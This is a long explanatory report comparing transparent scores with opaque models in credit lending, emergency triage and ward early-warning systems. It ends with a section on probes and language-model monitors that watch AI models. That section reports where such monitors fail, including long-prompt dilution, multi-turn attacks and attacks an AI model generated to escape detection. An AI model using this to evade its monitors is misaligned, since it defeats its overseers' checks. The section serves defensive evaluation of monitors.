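A lender can't tell from an AUROC difference of 0.012 how many loans will turn out differently. Chi and Birbil (2026) object in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* that AUROC also treats false positives and false negatives as equally serious.

The gaps between models can be converted roughly into numbers of defaults for a hypothetical lender that has 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 would default, and refuses the 2,000 with the riskiest scores. This assumes that the scores of good borrowers and of defaulters follow two bell curves of equal width. The home-equity figures then imply that the 8,000 approved loans would include 443 defaulters with logistic regression and 423 with XGBoost. By using XGBoost, the lender would replace 20 defaults with 20 good loans. Alternatively, it could keep the default rate it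 had with logistic regression and approve about 190 more people. On the same assumptions, the Taiwanese gap corresponds to a difference of about 84 defaults and the Lending Club gap to about four.

Chi and Birbil recommend comparing models by net benefit, which for a lender is

(defaulters refused − good borrowers refused × p/(1 − p)) / applicants

where p is the risk of default at which the lender stops lending. If a default costs £5,000 and a repaid loan earns £900, the lender breaks even at a risk of 900/5,900, or about 15%, so each good borrower refused counts as 0.18 of a default. (In the example, refusing the riskiest 2,000 puts the cut-off at about that level.) Logistic regression scores 0.0297 and XGBoost 0.0321. The difference is equivalent to about 24 defaults, or £118,000, per 10,000 applicants. A large bank would want that money. A small lender with 2,000 applicants a year would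 gain less than £24,000, which might not cover the cost of validating a model that nobody can read.

Alonso and Carbo, whom Schwartz and colleagues cite, measured the gain by its effect on the capital that regulators require a bank to hold against losses. They estimated that machine learning could reduce this capital by 12.4% to 17%. A bank would get the reduction only if its regulator accepted the model, so the estimate is better evidence of why banks want permission to use such models than of how many bad loans they would avoid.

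### Models between the two

Several designs try to capture the accuracy of boosting while keeping something that people can read.

Penalised logistic tree regression, which Dumitrescu and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds new inputs to the logistic formula. A tree with one split turns a characteristic into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the applicant uses more than 70% of the available credit. A tree with two splits does this for a pair of characteristics, such as low income together with a large loan. The regression then runs on the original characteristics and all these questions, with a penalty that pushes the coefficients of unhelpful terms to zero. Ten characteristics produce 10 single questions and 45 paired ones, which makes 65 candidate terms with the originals. Whether a person can read the resulting model depends on how many terms keep nonzero coefficients. In the Lending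 Club test, the method was less accurate than both XGBoost and the explainable boosting machine, but that dataset is a poor test of it because there was almost no gap in accuracy to close.

Kanziga and colleagues instead leave the scorecard alone and add a boosted correction. They had in mind borrowers with "thin files", who have little or no repayment history, as is common in much of East Africa. The steps are:

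1. A logistic scorecard predicts each borrower's probability of default.
2. XGBoost learns to predict the scorecard's errors.
3. The hybrid adds a fraction of the predicted error to the scorecard's probability. The fraction is largest when the scorecard is least certain, near 50%.
4. An "interpretability ratio" gives the scorecard's share of the two parts added together.

Suppose the scorecard estimates a borrower's risk at 30% and XGBoost predicts that this estimate is 10 points too low. With the settings chosen for the East African data, the hybrid adds 7 points, which makes its prediction 37%. The ratio of the scorecard's estimate to the hybrid's prediction is then 30/37, or 0.81. The team calls predictions with a ratio of at least 0.9 fully interpretable and those below 0.7 "ML-driven".

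The hybrid matched XGBoost on the Taiwanese data, with an AUROC of 0.776, but it relied on the opaque part for most people. 65% of predictions were ML-driven and only 6% were fully interpretable. The fully interpretable group had a default rate of nearly 70%. The authors warn that the formula partly produces this pattern, though it looks convenient for lenders, who have to give reasons to the high-risk people they refuse. With the same settings and the same predicted error of 10 points, a borrower with a 5% risk gets a correction of only 3 points and a ratio of 0.61. Low-risk borrowers tend to land in the ML-driven group simply because their risk is low.

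The East African test used survey data from 23,524 people. It predicted who had a bank account rather than who defaulted, because no public African data on defaults recorded enough about the borrowers' backgrounds. The scorecard reached 0.854, XGBoost 0.873 and the hybrid 0.869, so the hybrid closed about four-fifths of the gap between the other two. Rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get an ML-driven prediction, and people with primary schooling or less were 32 points more likely than the better educated. The paper treats these differences as a fairness problem. Some of the difference may again come from the formula, since groups with few bank accounts get low predicted probabilities and therefore low ratios.

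In this test, the hybrid reduced the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, from the scorecard's 0.158 to 0.085. Rescaling the scorecard's own probabilities to match observed rates reduced it to 0.088. That correction takes two numbers and leaves the scorecard readable, yet it achieved nearly all of the hybrid's improvement. Comparing a new model with an uncorrected scorecard can therefore overstate the benefit of replacing the scorecard.

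Georgantas and Richiardi go furthest towards readability. Their method boosts single-split trees, then adds together the splits that test the same condition. This produces a table of points that a person can total by hand, with 17 rules on average in their classification tests. On the home-equity data it scored 0.776, against 0.789 for ordinary logistic regression, so it closed none of the gap. The method allows each characteristic only a few cut-offs and no combinations, and on these data that loss of detail reduced performance more than boosting improved it. Chi and Birbil's whole-number scores, chosen by computer to maximise net benefit, do well against logistic regression and single decision trees, but that comparison doesn't include boosted models.

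| Design | Data | Share of the gap closed | Readable by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | Lending Club | All, and slightly more | Yes, from printed curves, without pairs |
| Penalised logistic tree regression | Lending Club | Still behind XGBoost | If few terms survive |
| Scorecard plus boosted correction | Taiwan | All | Scorecard part only |
| Scorecard plus boosted correction | East Africa | About four-fifths | Scorecard part only |
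| Boosted point table | FICO home equity | None | Yes |

No design here was tested on all of these datasets, so the table doesn't support a ranking. It does suggest that a lender comparing its scorecard with XGBoost should also test a model built from curves.

### Applicants the old scorecard turned away

All of these comparisons require data on who defaulted, which a lender has only for the applicants it accepted. Sudjianto and Burakov built a simulation that showed every applicant's outcome. An earlier lending policy accepted 69% of applicants, and 3.3% of those defaulted, compared with 8.7% of all applicants. So about 21% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, and nearly three-quarters of all would-be defaulters are missing from the lender's records.

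If the lender decided using only the credit file, the records can still be a fair guide to people like those it accepted, because two applicants with identical files have the same risk whether or not one of them got a loan. But the records are no guide to applicants whose files are of a kind the lender never accepts. They are also misleading if staff used information that isn't in the file, such as an impression from an interview, because an accepted applicant with a poor file may be safer than a typical applicant with the same file.

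Because rejected applicants have no recorded outcomes, comparisons on past loans are biased against the old scorecard. Every recorded default comes from an applicant the old scorecard approved, so at its own cut-off it appears to catch none, and a new model that catches any will look better. The missing data also lower the old scorecard's AUROC, because they include the applicants it scored as riskiest. By contrast, reviewing only the old monitor's alarms makes the new monitor look worse.

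Banks call the model in use the champion and the candidate to replace it the challenger. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (Rida, 2019) compared an XGBoost challenger with a real bank's model for car loans and reported a drastic improvement in the share of defaults caught. Two of the study's choices are worth copying: testing the challenger on loans from a later period, and building a version limited to the bank's original 13 variables, which helps to separate the benefit of a better method from the benefit of more data.

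Rida also ran a swap-set analysis, which looks at the applicants on whom the two models disagree. Suppose each model refuses 2,000 of 10,000 applicants and they agree on 1,400 of them:

| | Challenger accepts | Challenger refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Champion accepts | 7,400 (outcomes known) | 600 (72 defaulted) |
| Champion refuses | 600 (outcomes unknown) | 1,400 (outcomes unknown) |

Switching to the challenger would avoid the 72 defaults but add any defaults among the 600 people it would newly accept. If 6% of them default, the switch prevents 36 defaults overall, but if 15% do, it causes 18 more. Past records don't show which rate is right, and a model's own predictions for these people can't be relied on to estimate it, because the accuracy of those predictions is in doubt.

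A lender can find out by lending to some of them. If it lent to 300 people chosen at random from that group and the true default rate were 6%, its estimate would be accurate to within about 2.7 percentage points. At the prices given earlier, the experiment makes money as long as fewer than 15% default, though a default also harms the borrower. Many lenders retire a champion on weaker evidence than this, and I expect few do so on stronger evidence.

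The default rate among the same 600 people determines whether the old scorecard should keep its power to refuse applicants. If 6% of them default, lending to them earns about £328,000 after losses, and a parallel alarm that refuses anyone whom either model rejects would lose that profit. Keeping the old scorecard running without the power to refuse costs much less, and gives the lender something to compare the new model with when the economy changes.

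### Reasons for a refusal

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must also give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them they have the right to ask for them. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored. The official commentary suggests finding these reasons by comparing the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants.

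A lender using a scorecard can find the main reasons for a refusal by subtraction. Suppose applicants just above the pass mark average 4 points for credit use and −2 for late payments, and a refused applicant scores −32 and −10. The refused applicant falls short by 36 and 8 points, so heavy use of credit is the main reason. A different comparison group could change the order of the reasons, but anyone with the scorecard and the averages can check the arithmetic.

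In a boosted model, the effect of late payments depends on the rest of the file, so there is no single number of points to subtract. A common solution uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. The calculation starts with the file of an applicant who passed, replaces one group of characteristics at a time with the refused applicant's, and measures how much the score changes. It averages each group's effect over every possible order of replacement. These averages add up exactly to the difference between the two scores.

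The main reason given for refusing a loan can depend on which approved applicants are used for comparison, even when the applicant and the model stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. When the researchers chose those 50 for their similarity to the applicant instead of at random, the main reason changed for 32% of refused applicants. In one case, which they picked because it was extreme, the applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. Compared with the random group, late payments were the main reason and credit use slightly helped the application. The similar group also had late payments but used only 27% of their credit on average, so credit use became the main reason.

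Model error mattered less than the choice of comparison group. With the comparison group held fixed, the fitted model and the true risk formula produced the same main reason for 93% of refused applicants. A bank that greatly improved its model could therefore still have to defend its choice of comparison group.

The paper proposes a different measure, conditional weight of evidence, which is how much one characteristic adds once the lender knows everything else in the file. If people with the same remaining record default 10% of the time, and learning about the applicant's credit use raises that to 20%, the odds of default rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. The conditional weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81. A positive value here means more risk, the opposite of the convention in the scorecard above. In the simulation, the best method estimated this quantity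 for credit use with a typical error of 0.17, while the true values varied between applicants with a standard deviation of 0.51.

This could help a credit analyst who wants to understand a file, but the authors say it isn't a legal reason for refusal. It compares the applicant with people whose files are otherwise the same, whereas a legal reason has to explain why the score fell short. It can also hide information. If a file records the same late payment in two places, both entries get a value of zero, because each adds nothing once the other is known.

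Missing outcomes also make these estimates less accurate. When the researchers trained models only on accepted applicants, the typical error for late payments rose from 0.21 to 0.50. The error also grew for the age of the credit file, which the earlier lending policy had ignored, so part of the increase came from having fewer loans and defaults to learn from.

### What US bank supervisors ask for

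The law requires lenders to give reasons, but the rules on testing a model are much looser. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The new version mainly applies to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it says that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

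It describes good practices that can apply to a challenger test. Developers may test a model on data from another period, validation generally comes before first use, and independent experts should have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. It covers boosted credit models but excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the examination guidance on credit scoring models that the agency had used since 1997. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the US government's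 new name for AI, says the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. The framework lets a bank classify the risk of an AI use by its possible consequences and the degree of human oversight, rather than by the technology's sophistication.

The campaign group Better Markets says the framework is too weak because it ignores the risk of unfair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Neither document specifies how much better a challenger must be or requires a bank to learn what happens to the people its old scorecard refused, so a bank that wants to know will have to set its own tests.

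## Comparisons on past patients: triage scales and early warning scores

Hospitals avoid the lenders' biggest problem because they learn what happened to nearly every patient, whatever score the old monitor gave. But staff treat the patients who look ill, which makes the outcomes harder to interpret. If a doctor rescues someone in time, the record shows that the patient survived, much as it would for someone who was never in danger. Comparisons on past patients mostly favour the best machine-learned monitors, although in one comparison a widely sold opaque product did worse than a score that nurses add up by hand.

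### Triage on arrival

Emergency departments sort patients by urgency as they arrive. Many use a scale with five levels, from 1 for people who need treatment at once to 5 for those who can safely wait. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester, Canadian and Korean scales. Staff assign a level based on the patient's complaint and vital signs, a clinical assessment, and the resources the patient will probably need.

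These scales are only partly transparent. Anyone can read the rules, but some of the inputs depend on a nurse's judgement, so two nurses may give the same patient different levels. Rating a patient's urgency too low is a miss, and rating it too high is a false alarm.

The same scale can perform very differently from one hospital to another. *Inter hospital external validation of interpretable machine learning based triage score* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports how many patients at each triage level died within two days of arriving at three Korean hospitals. The table treats levels 1 and 2 as an alarm. Its miss rates, false-alarm rates and triage AUROCs are calculated from those counts.

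| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within two days | 445 | 464 | 379 |
| Deaths placed at levels 3–5 (misses) | 224 (50%) | 133 (29%) | 48 (13%) |
| Other patients placed at levels 1–2 (false alarms) | 9.7% | 11.2% | 14.9% |
| AUROC of the triage level | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| AUROC of a new points score | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Some of the misses were probably not mistakes. At hospital A, 74% of the patients who died had a history of cancer, and some may have arrived near the end of life, when urgent treatment could change little.

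The last row shows a points score that Yu and colleagues built separately for each hospital. Software ranked the information available at triage by how well it predicted death, then assigned the points. The score uses eight items, such as age, pulse and consciousness, so a nurse could add it up. It beat the triage level by 0.14 at hospital A but by only 0.02 at hospital C. The score did about equally well at every hospital, so the benefit of switching depended almost entirely on how well each hospital's triage already predicted death. The comparison favours the new score somewhat, because the team fitted it to predict death, while triage nurses were judging urgency.

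Because the score is readable, doctors can see how it differs between hospitals. An age of 80 or more adds 4 points at hospital A and 20 at hospital B. But swapping the two scores lowered AUROC only slightly, from 0.913 to 0.893 at hospital A and from 0.919 to 0.912 at hospital B.

### What AUROC leaves out

Ashour and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of digital triage, but could pool only four, published between 2018 and 2021. All four tested AI models that predicted critical illness in adults. The models' pooled AUROC was 0.874, and each study also reported a figure for conventional triage:

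| AI model | Conventional triage | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.894 | 0.797 | 0.097 |
| 0.860 | 0.740 | 0.120 |
| 0.876 | 0.768 | 0.108 |
| 0.861 | 0.796 | 0.065 |

The pooled figure covers only the AI models. The reviewers could not pool the differences between AI and conventional triage because the studies did not report how precise the paired comparisons were. They expect such a model to have an AUROC between 0.803 and 0.922 in a new setting, and the bottom of that range is barely above the best result for conventional triage. They judged only one of the review's 14 prediction-model studies to have a low risk of bias.

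Part of the difference may be because the scales have only five levels. Two patients at level 3 count as a tie, whereas a model that outputs a probability can nearly always rank one above the other. That ranking helps only if it changes who sees a doctor first, which it won't if the department treats everyone at level 3 in order of arrival.

Ashour and colleagues warn that a model with a higher AUROC may not make better decisions at the thresholds a department would use. To illustrate the trade-off, they modelled 10,000 visits under assumed thresholds and rates of critical illness. In their model, AI triage missed 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients and raised 45 to 120 more false alarms. Even the least favourable combination, 120 more false alarms for 12 fewer misses, would be worthwhile if a miss did more than ten times as much harm as a false alarm. But nurses could also reduce misses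 by moving more borderline patients up to level 2. A fair test would compare misses when both methods raise the same number of false alarms.

What the model learns to predict also matters. Agius, Cassar and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level, hospital admission, and admitting ward*, trained XGBoost on 653,546 emergency visits in Malta to predict the triage levels staff had assigned. It matched them 75% of the time, or 76% with blood results added. If staff habitually underestimate the urgency of some group of patients, a model that copies them perfectly will do the same and still score 100%. Such a model could save nurses time, but its accuracy is not evidence that it would catch more emergencies.

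### Adding up an early warning score

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) leaves less to judgement. Here is a patient scored with the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017):

| Measurement | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 a minute | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mmHg | 1 |
| Pulse | 112 a minute | 2 |
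| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| Total | | 7 |

No single reading is extreme, but the total is high enough to call a team with critical care skills. If the pulse were two beats a minute lower, at 110, the patient would score 6 and get a less senior response. The total also does not reflect earlier scores, so a patient who has scored 7 for a week gets the same total as one who has risen from 1 to 7 since this morning.

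Staff use the score to decide how soon to check the patient again. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets the minimum frequency of checks at every 12 hours for a score of 0, every four to six hours for 1 to 4, and every hour for 5 or more. A patient whose score is misleadingly low therefore also waits longer for the next check.

Before the launch of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), members of the group that designed it tested it against 33 other early warning scores, using 198,755 sets of readings from 35,585 admissions to a British hospital. NEWS was the best at predicting cardiac arrest, unplanned admission to intensive care or death within 24 hours. The Royal College of Physicians tells staff not to use NEWS for children under 16 or in pregnancy, and says that their own concern about a patient always overrides a low score.

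### Six scores at seven hospital campuses

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared NEWS with newer scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven Health System campuses between 2019 and 2023. A stay counted as a bad case if the patient died on a ward or went straight from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours of a score, which happened in 16,693 stays (4.6%).

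Three of the six scores were points tables: NEWS, its 2017 revision NEWS2, and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The other three were proprietary: eCART, which uses gradient boosting, the Rothman Index, and the Epic Deterioration Index. No peer-reviewed account of the Epic index's development exists, though Epic's record systems covered 48% of US acute-care hospital beds in 2022.

The team compared alarms by using a NEWS score of 7 as the high-risk threshold and setting the other scores' thresholds to flag about the same share of harmless readings.

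| Score | AUROC | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 46,682 | 12,711 | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 50,512 | 10,924 | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 51,491 | 11,238 | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 29,036 | 7,927 | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 37,996 | 8,967 | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 60,547 | 10,828 | 5 hours |

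eCART caught 1,473 more deteriorating patients than NEWS while alerting on 4,809 fewer. Its miss rate was 24%, against 33% for NEWS, and its false-alarm rate was 9.8%, against 11.6%. A hospital does not need to put a price on misses and false alarms to choose between them on these figures, because eCART was better on both. It also had the highest AUROC at every campus, ahead of NEWS by between 0.054 and 0.085.

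The Epic index caught 2,271 fewer deteriorating patients than NEWS, though it alerted on 13,495 fewer patients. The comparison is clearer at the moderate-risk threshold, a NEWS score of 5, where the team matched the two tools on the share of dangerous readings caught. There the Epic index was worse on both counts, catching 370 fewer deteriorating patients than NEWS and alerting on 6,170 more patients. Its AUROC was lower than that of NEWS at all seven campuses.

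False-alarm rates look much lower when a supplier counts readings instead of patients. A NEWS score of 7 flagged only 1.5% of harmless readings. But staff measure each patient many times, and 11.6% of the patients who never deteriorated had at least one alert.

The median warning times also need careful reading, because the team counted each missed patient as having had zero hours of warning. A low median can therefore reflect late alerts, missed patients or both. The Epic index missed 46% of deteriorations, and those zeros alone bring its median close to zero. The Rothman Index missed more than half, so its median is exactly zero however early its other alerts came.

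At the moderate threshold, NEWS and the Epic index both gave a median of 31 hours of warning, and eCART gave 22. NEWS and eCART caught almost the same number of patients (14,055 and 13,989), but NEWS alerted on 115,301 stays and eCART on 73,761. Some of NEWS's extra warning may come from alerting on nearly a third of all patients. A hospital would have to decide whether nine more hours are worth about 41,500 more false alarms, and records can't show what staff would have done with the time.

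### How far to trust the result

AgileMD, which makes eCART, lists the study's lead author, Dana Edelson, as its co-founder and chief medical officer. The paper's disclosures say that Edelson owns equity in the company and receives royalties from a patent on eCART. Matthew Churpek, who took part in the statistical analysis, also receives royalties. These interests affect the finding against Epic as well as the one in favour of eCART, because the two products compete. The results were consistent across campuses, so they are unlikely to be a fluke, but the choice of outcome or threshold could still have favoured one product. A team with no stake should repeat the comparison before hospitals rely on its exact figures.

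In earlier studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University, the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS. Edelson and colleagues point out that these studies defined deterioration differently. The Vanderbilt study counted calls to a rapid response team as deterioration, and staff who could see the Epic score may have made some of those calls because of it.

Live use could have distorted the Yale results too. The Epic and Rothman scores were running in the hospitals during the study, while the team calculated the others afterwards. Response-team nurses at four campuses received mobile alerts. An alert would count as a false alarm if it led staff to prevent a deterioration, but as a correct alarm if it prompted a transfer to intensive care. NEWS beat the Epic index by 0.012 to 0.031 in AUROC at those four campuses and by 0.012 to 0.057 at the other three, so the alerts probably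 do not explain the ranking.

Whichever of NEWS and the Epic index is better, opacity was a poor guide to accuracy. By AUROC, the three proprietary scores came first, fourth and fifth out of six. Clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration was little better. At the time of the study, the agency had cleared only two general early warning scores, eCART and the Rothman Index, and the Rothman Index had about the same AUROC as NEWS. A hospital that assumes a proprietary AI score must be more accurate than its paper chart could buy one that misses more patients.

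eCART's lead may also owe as much to its inputs as to its method. It uses dozens of extra inputs, including trends over time, which probably reduce false alarms from patients whose readings are always abnormal but stable. Two of its most heavily weighted inputs, the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours, appear in none of the other five scores. Both would fit on a points table. Nobody in this comparison built a readable score from eCART's inputs, so it leaves open how much of the 0.066 gap a hospital could close without giving up transparency.

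The published totals also don't show whether NEWS would be worth keeping alongside eCART. At the high threshold, eCART missed 3,982 deteriorating patients. The paper reports how many patients each score caught but not which ones, so we can't tell whether NEWS caught most of those 3,982 or none. A hospital with the same records could find out by cross-tabulating the two scores' alerts. If NEWS caught 1,000 of them, retiring NEWS would raise the miss rate from 18% to 24%.

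### The pneumonia patients with asthma

The neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk came from a project in the 1990s. Gregory Cooper and colleagues were comparing ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

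A different program in the same project learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because they usually got intensive care. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the researchers inferred the neural network must have learned the same pattern, because it had learned from the same kind of records. They never read the rule in the network itself.

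The researchers knew several ways to remove the error from the network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they decided not to use the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care and so look safe to send home. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had made the same mistake about asthma, but in a single weight that they could change.

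Accuracy figures cannot reveal this kind of fault. Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they go straight to intensive care, and that 20% would die at home. A model that gives them a 5% risk matches the records. If a hospital relied on that estimate and sent these patients home, 150 more of every 1,000 would die. Correcting the estimate to 20% would make the model safer but make it look less accurate in the test. A larger test would not help, because all the extra records would come from hospitals that gave these patients the same intensive care.

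In 2015 Caruana's team returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, using an early version of the curve-based model that later did well on the Lending Club loans. The model had 46 curves, one for each patient characteristic, and ten terms for pairs of characteristics. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The readable model roughly matched the old neural network, since it beat logistic regression by 0.015 and the network had beaten it by only about 0.02 on these data.

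The curves showed several problems that were not visible in the AUROC. The asthma error appeared again, along with two similar patterns that the original project had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more intensive care. The curve for heart rate had an odd gap, and the team found that every rate between 40 and 120 had been recorded as zero.

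The team could not decide what to do about each pattern just by reading the model. They only suspected that treatment explained the results for lung disease and chest pain, and wanted to investigate further before editing those curves. Size was also a limit, because the same method produced more than 4,000 terms when the team used it to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They examined the predictions for three patients instead of the whole model.

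Like London, Caruana (2022) judges the pneumonia model by its use, and says the unedited version is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment.

Monitors for hospital wards partly avoid the asthma problem when a transfer to intensive care counts as a bad outcome, as it did in the Yale comparison. Rushing asthma patients to intensive care would then raise a model's estimate of their risk. But good treatment on the ward can still lead a model to underestimate risk. Suppose nurses closely watch everyone who has had a certain operation and treat each problem early. Few of these patients will die or need intensive care, so a model that has the operation as an input may learn to rate them as low-risk. NEWS can't make this particular mistake, because it does not use operations as an input. If a hospital reduced the extra nursing because an opaque score rated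 these patients as low-risk, it could not have used its past records to check whether this was safe, because they contain no patients who went without that care.

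## Laboratory tests of monitors for AI models

Hospital records don't always show whether staff rescued a patient or the patient was never in danger. AI developers avoid this problem by writing or collecting dangerous requests, mixing them with harmless ones and counting how many of the dangerous ones each monitor catches. However, real attackers may behave differently from the people or programs that produced the test.

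The main tests compare opaque monitors with one another, usually a probe with a language-model monitor. They help a developer that wants to replace one opaque monitor with another or combine two, but they don't show how much a written rule or a scorecard would have caught in the same cases.

### How each monitor reaches a verdict

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of activations for each one. A linear probe scores each token by taking a weighted sum of its activations. The developer then has to combine thousands of token scores into one verdict, most simply by averaging them. Other probes take the highest score, or the highest average over a short stretch of text, and attention probes learn which tokens should count most.

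A language-model monitor reads the text itself. A developer can give the model fixed instructions followed by the conversation and ask for a verdict. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) instead got a graded score by giving the model two possible continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other calling it low-stakes, and comparing the probabilities the model assigned to them. If the first is three times as likely as the second, the score is 0.75. Developers can also retrain a language model on labelled examples to output a score directly, and they usually call the result a classifier.

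Probes need far less computation than language-model monitors because they reuse activations that the watched model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. But a probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so a developer needs a new probe for each new model. A company that rents access to someone else's model usually can't see its activations. A language-model monitor needs only the text and can stay in place when the watched model changes.

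Reading a language-model monitor's instructions isn't enough to audit it, because models given the same instructions can reach different verdicts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested several Gemini models with the same instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% of short requests for help with cyberattacks, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16% but raised about half as many false alarms on harmless security questions. The two models had in effect applied different thresholds to the same written policy.

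An auditor can at least see which words raised a probe's score. McKenzie's team found that their probe flagged a harmless message about leaving through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". That explains one false alarm but doesn't show the auditor which other words might cause one.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which an AI model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment. They used GPT-4o to write the training examples and tested the probes on six existing datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health.

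The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as medium-sized language models that need around a million times as much computation. But when the threshold let each monitor flag only 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. If 1% of live conversations were high-stakes, about 30% of the probe's alarms and 36% of the language model's would be correct at that threshold. The team concludes that neither monitor should act alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

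GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations, and the team discarded those it labelled ambiguous. They checked samples of the labels by hand and found good agreement. Live traffic would probably be harder, because a monitor in service has to judge the ambiguous cases too.

Adding just 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted language model. The team did not retrain the language models on the same examples, so this comparison favours the probe. The result still suggests that staff could use a silent run to label some live cases and retrain the probe before anyone acts on its scores.

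The probe was also useful for choosing which conversations a language model should read. One retrained 8-billion-parameter model did equally well whether it read every conversation or only the 40% the probe was least certain about. When it read only those 40%, the final score for each was the average of the model's score and the probe's.

### Short training inputs and long attacks

Kramár's team built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to identify because people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The team trained most of the probes only on short prompts. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations did not fit into the processors' memory.

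The researchers then tested the monitors on short and long prompts. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code. The long attacks were produced in a similar way.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 9% | 6% | 14% | 0.7% |
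| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9% | 1% | 29% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest single tokens | 8% | 0% | 3% | 44% |
| Probe using the highest ten-token stretch | 9% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% |

On short prompts, Flash and the attention probe had similar miss rates, 9% and 10%, but the same probe missed 88% of attacks on long prompts. A comparison limited to short prompts would have supported replacing Flash with the probe.

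Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because the harmless text outweighs the harmful request. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores +5 and each harmless token scores −1. If the attack is inside a 900,000-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −1, which is the average for a harmless prompt.

Taking the highest token score prevents this dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, and tokens are independent, the probe flags about 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and about 59% of those with 900,000. The team's preferred design takes a weighted average of the scores in every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a single odd token has less influence but a short attack still stands out. It caught nearly all the long attacks after training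 only on short prompts.

Even that probe did worse than Flash on some kinds of attack. It missed about twice as many of the attacks that unfolded over several turns, and it missed 42% of the attacks that an AI model generated to escape detection, compared with 21% for Flash. It did better on a collection of known jailbreaks, missing 2% compared with Flash's 9%. Kramár and colleagues found no monitor that was best on every type of case, and they warn that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

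The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe that did about as well as the team's own. Some of the later programs contained comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one of the prompts had asked for crazy suggestions. The best explanation an auditor could get for the probe's design would be its test score.

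### Letting the language model decide unclear cases

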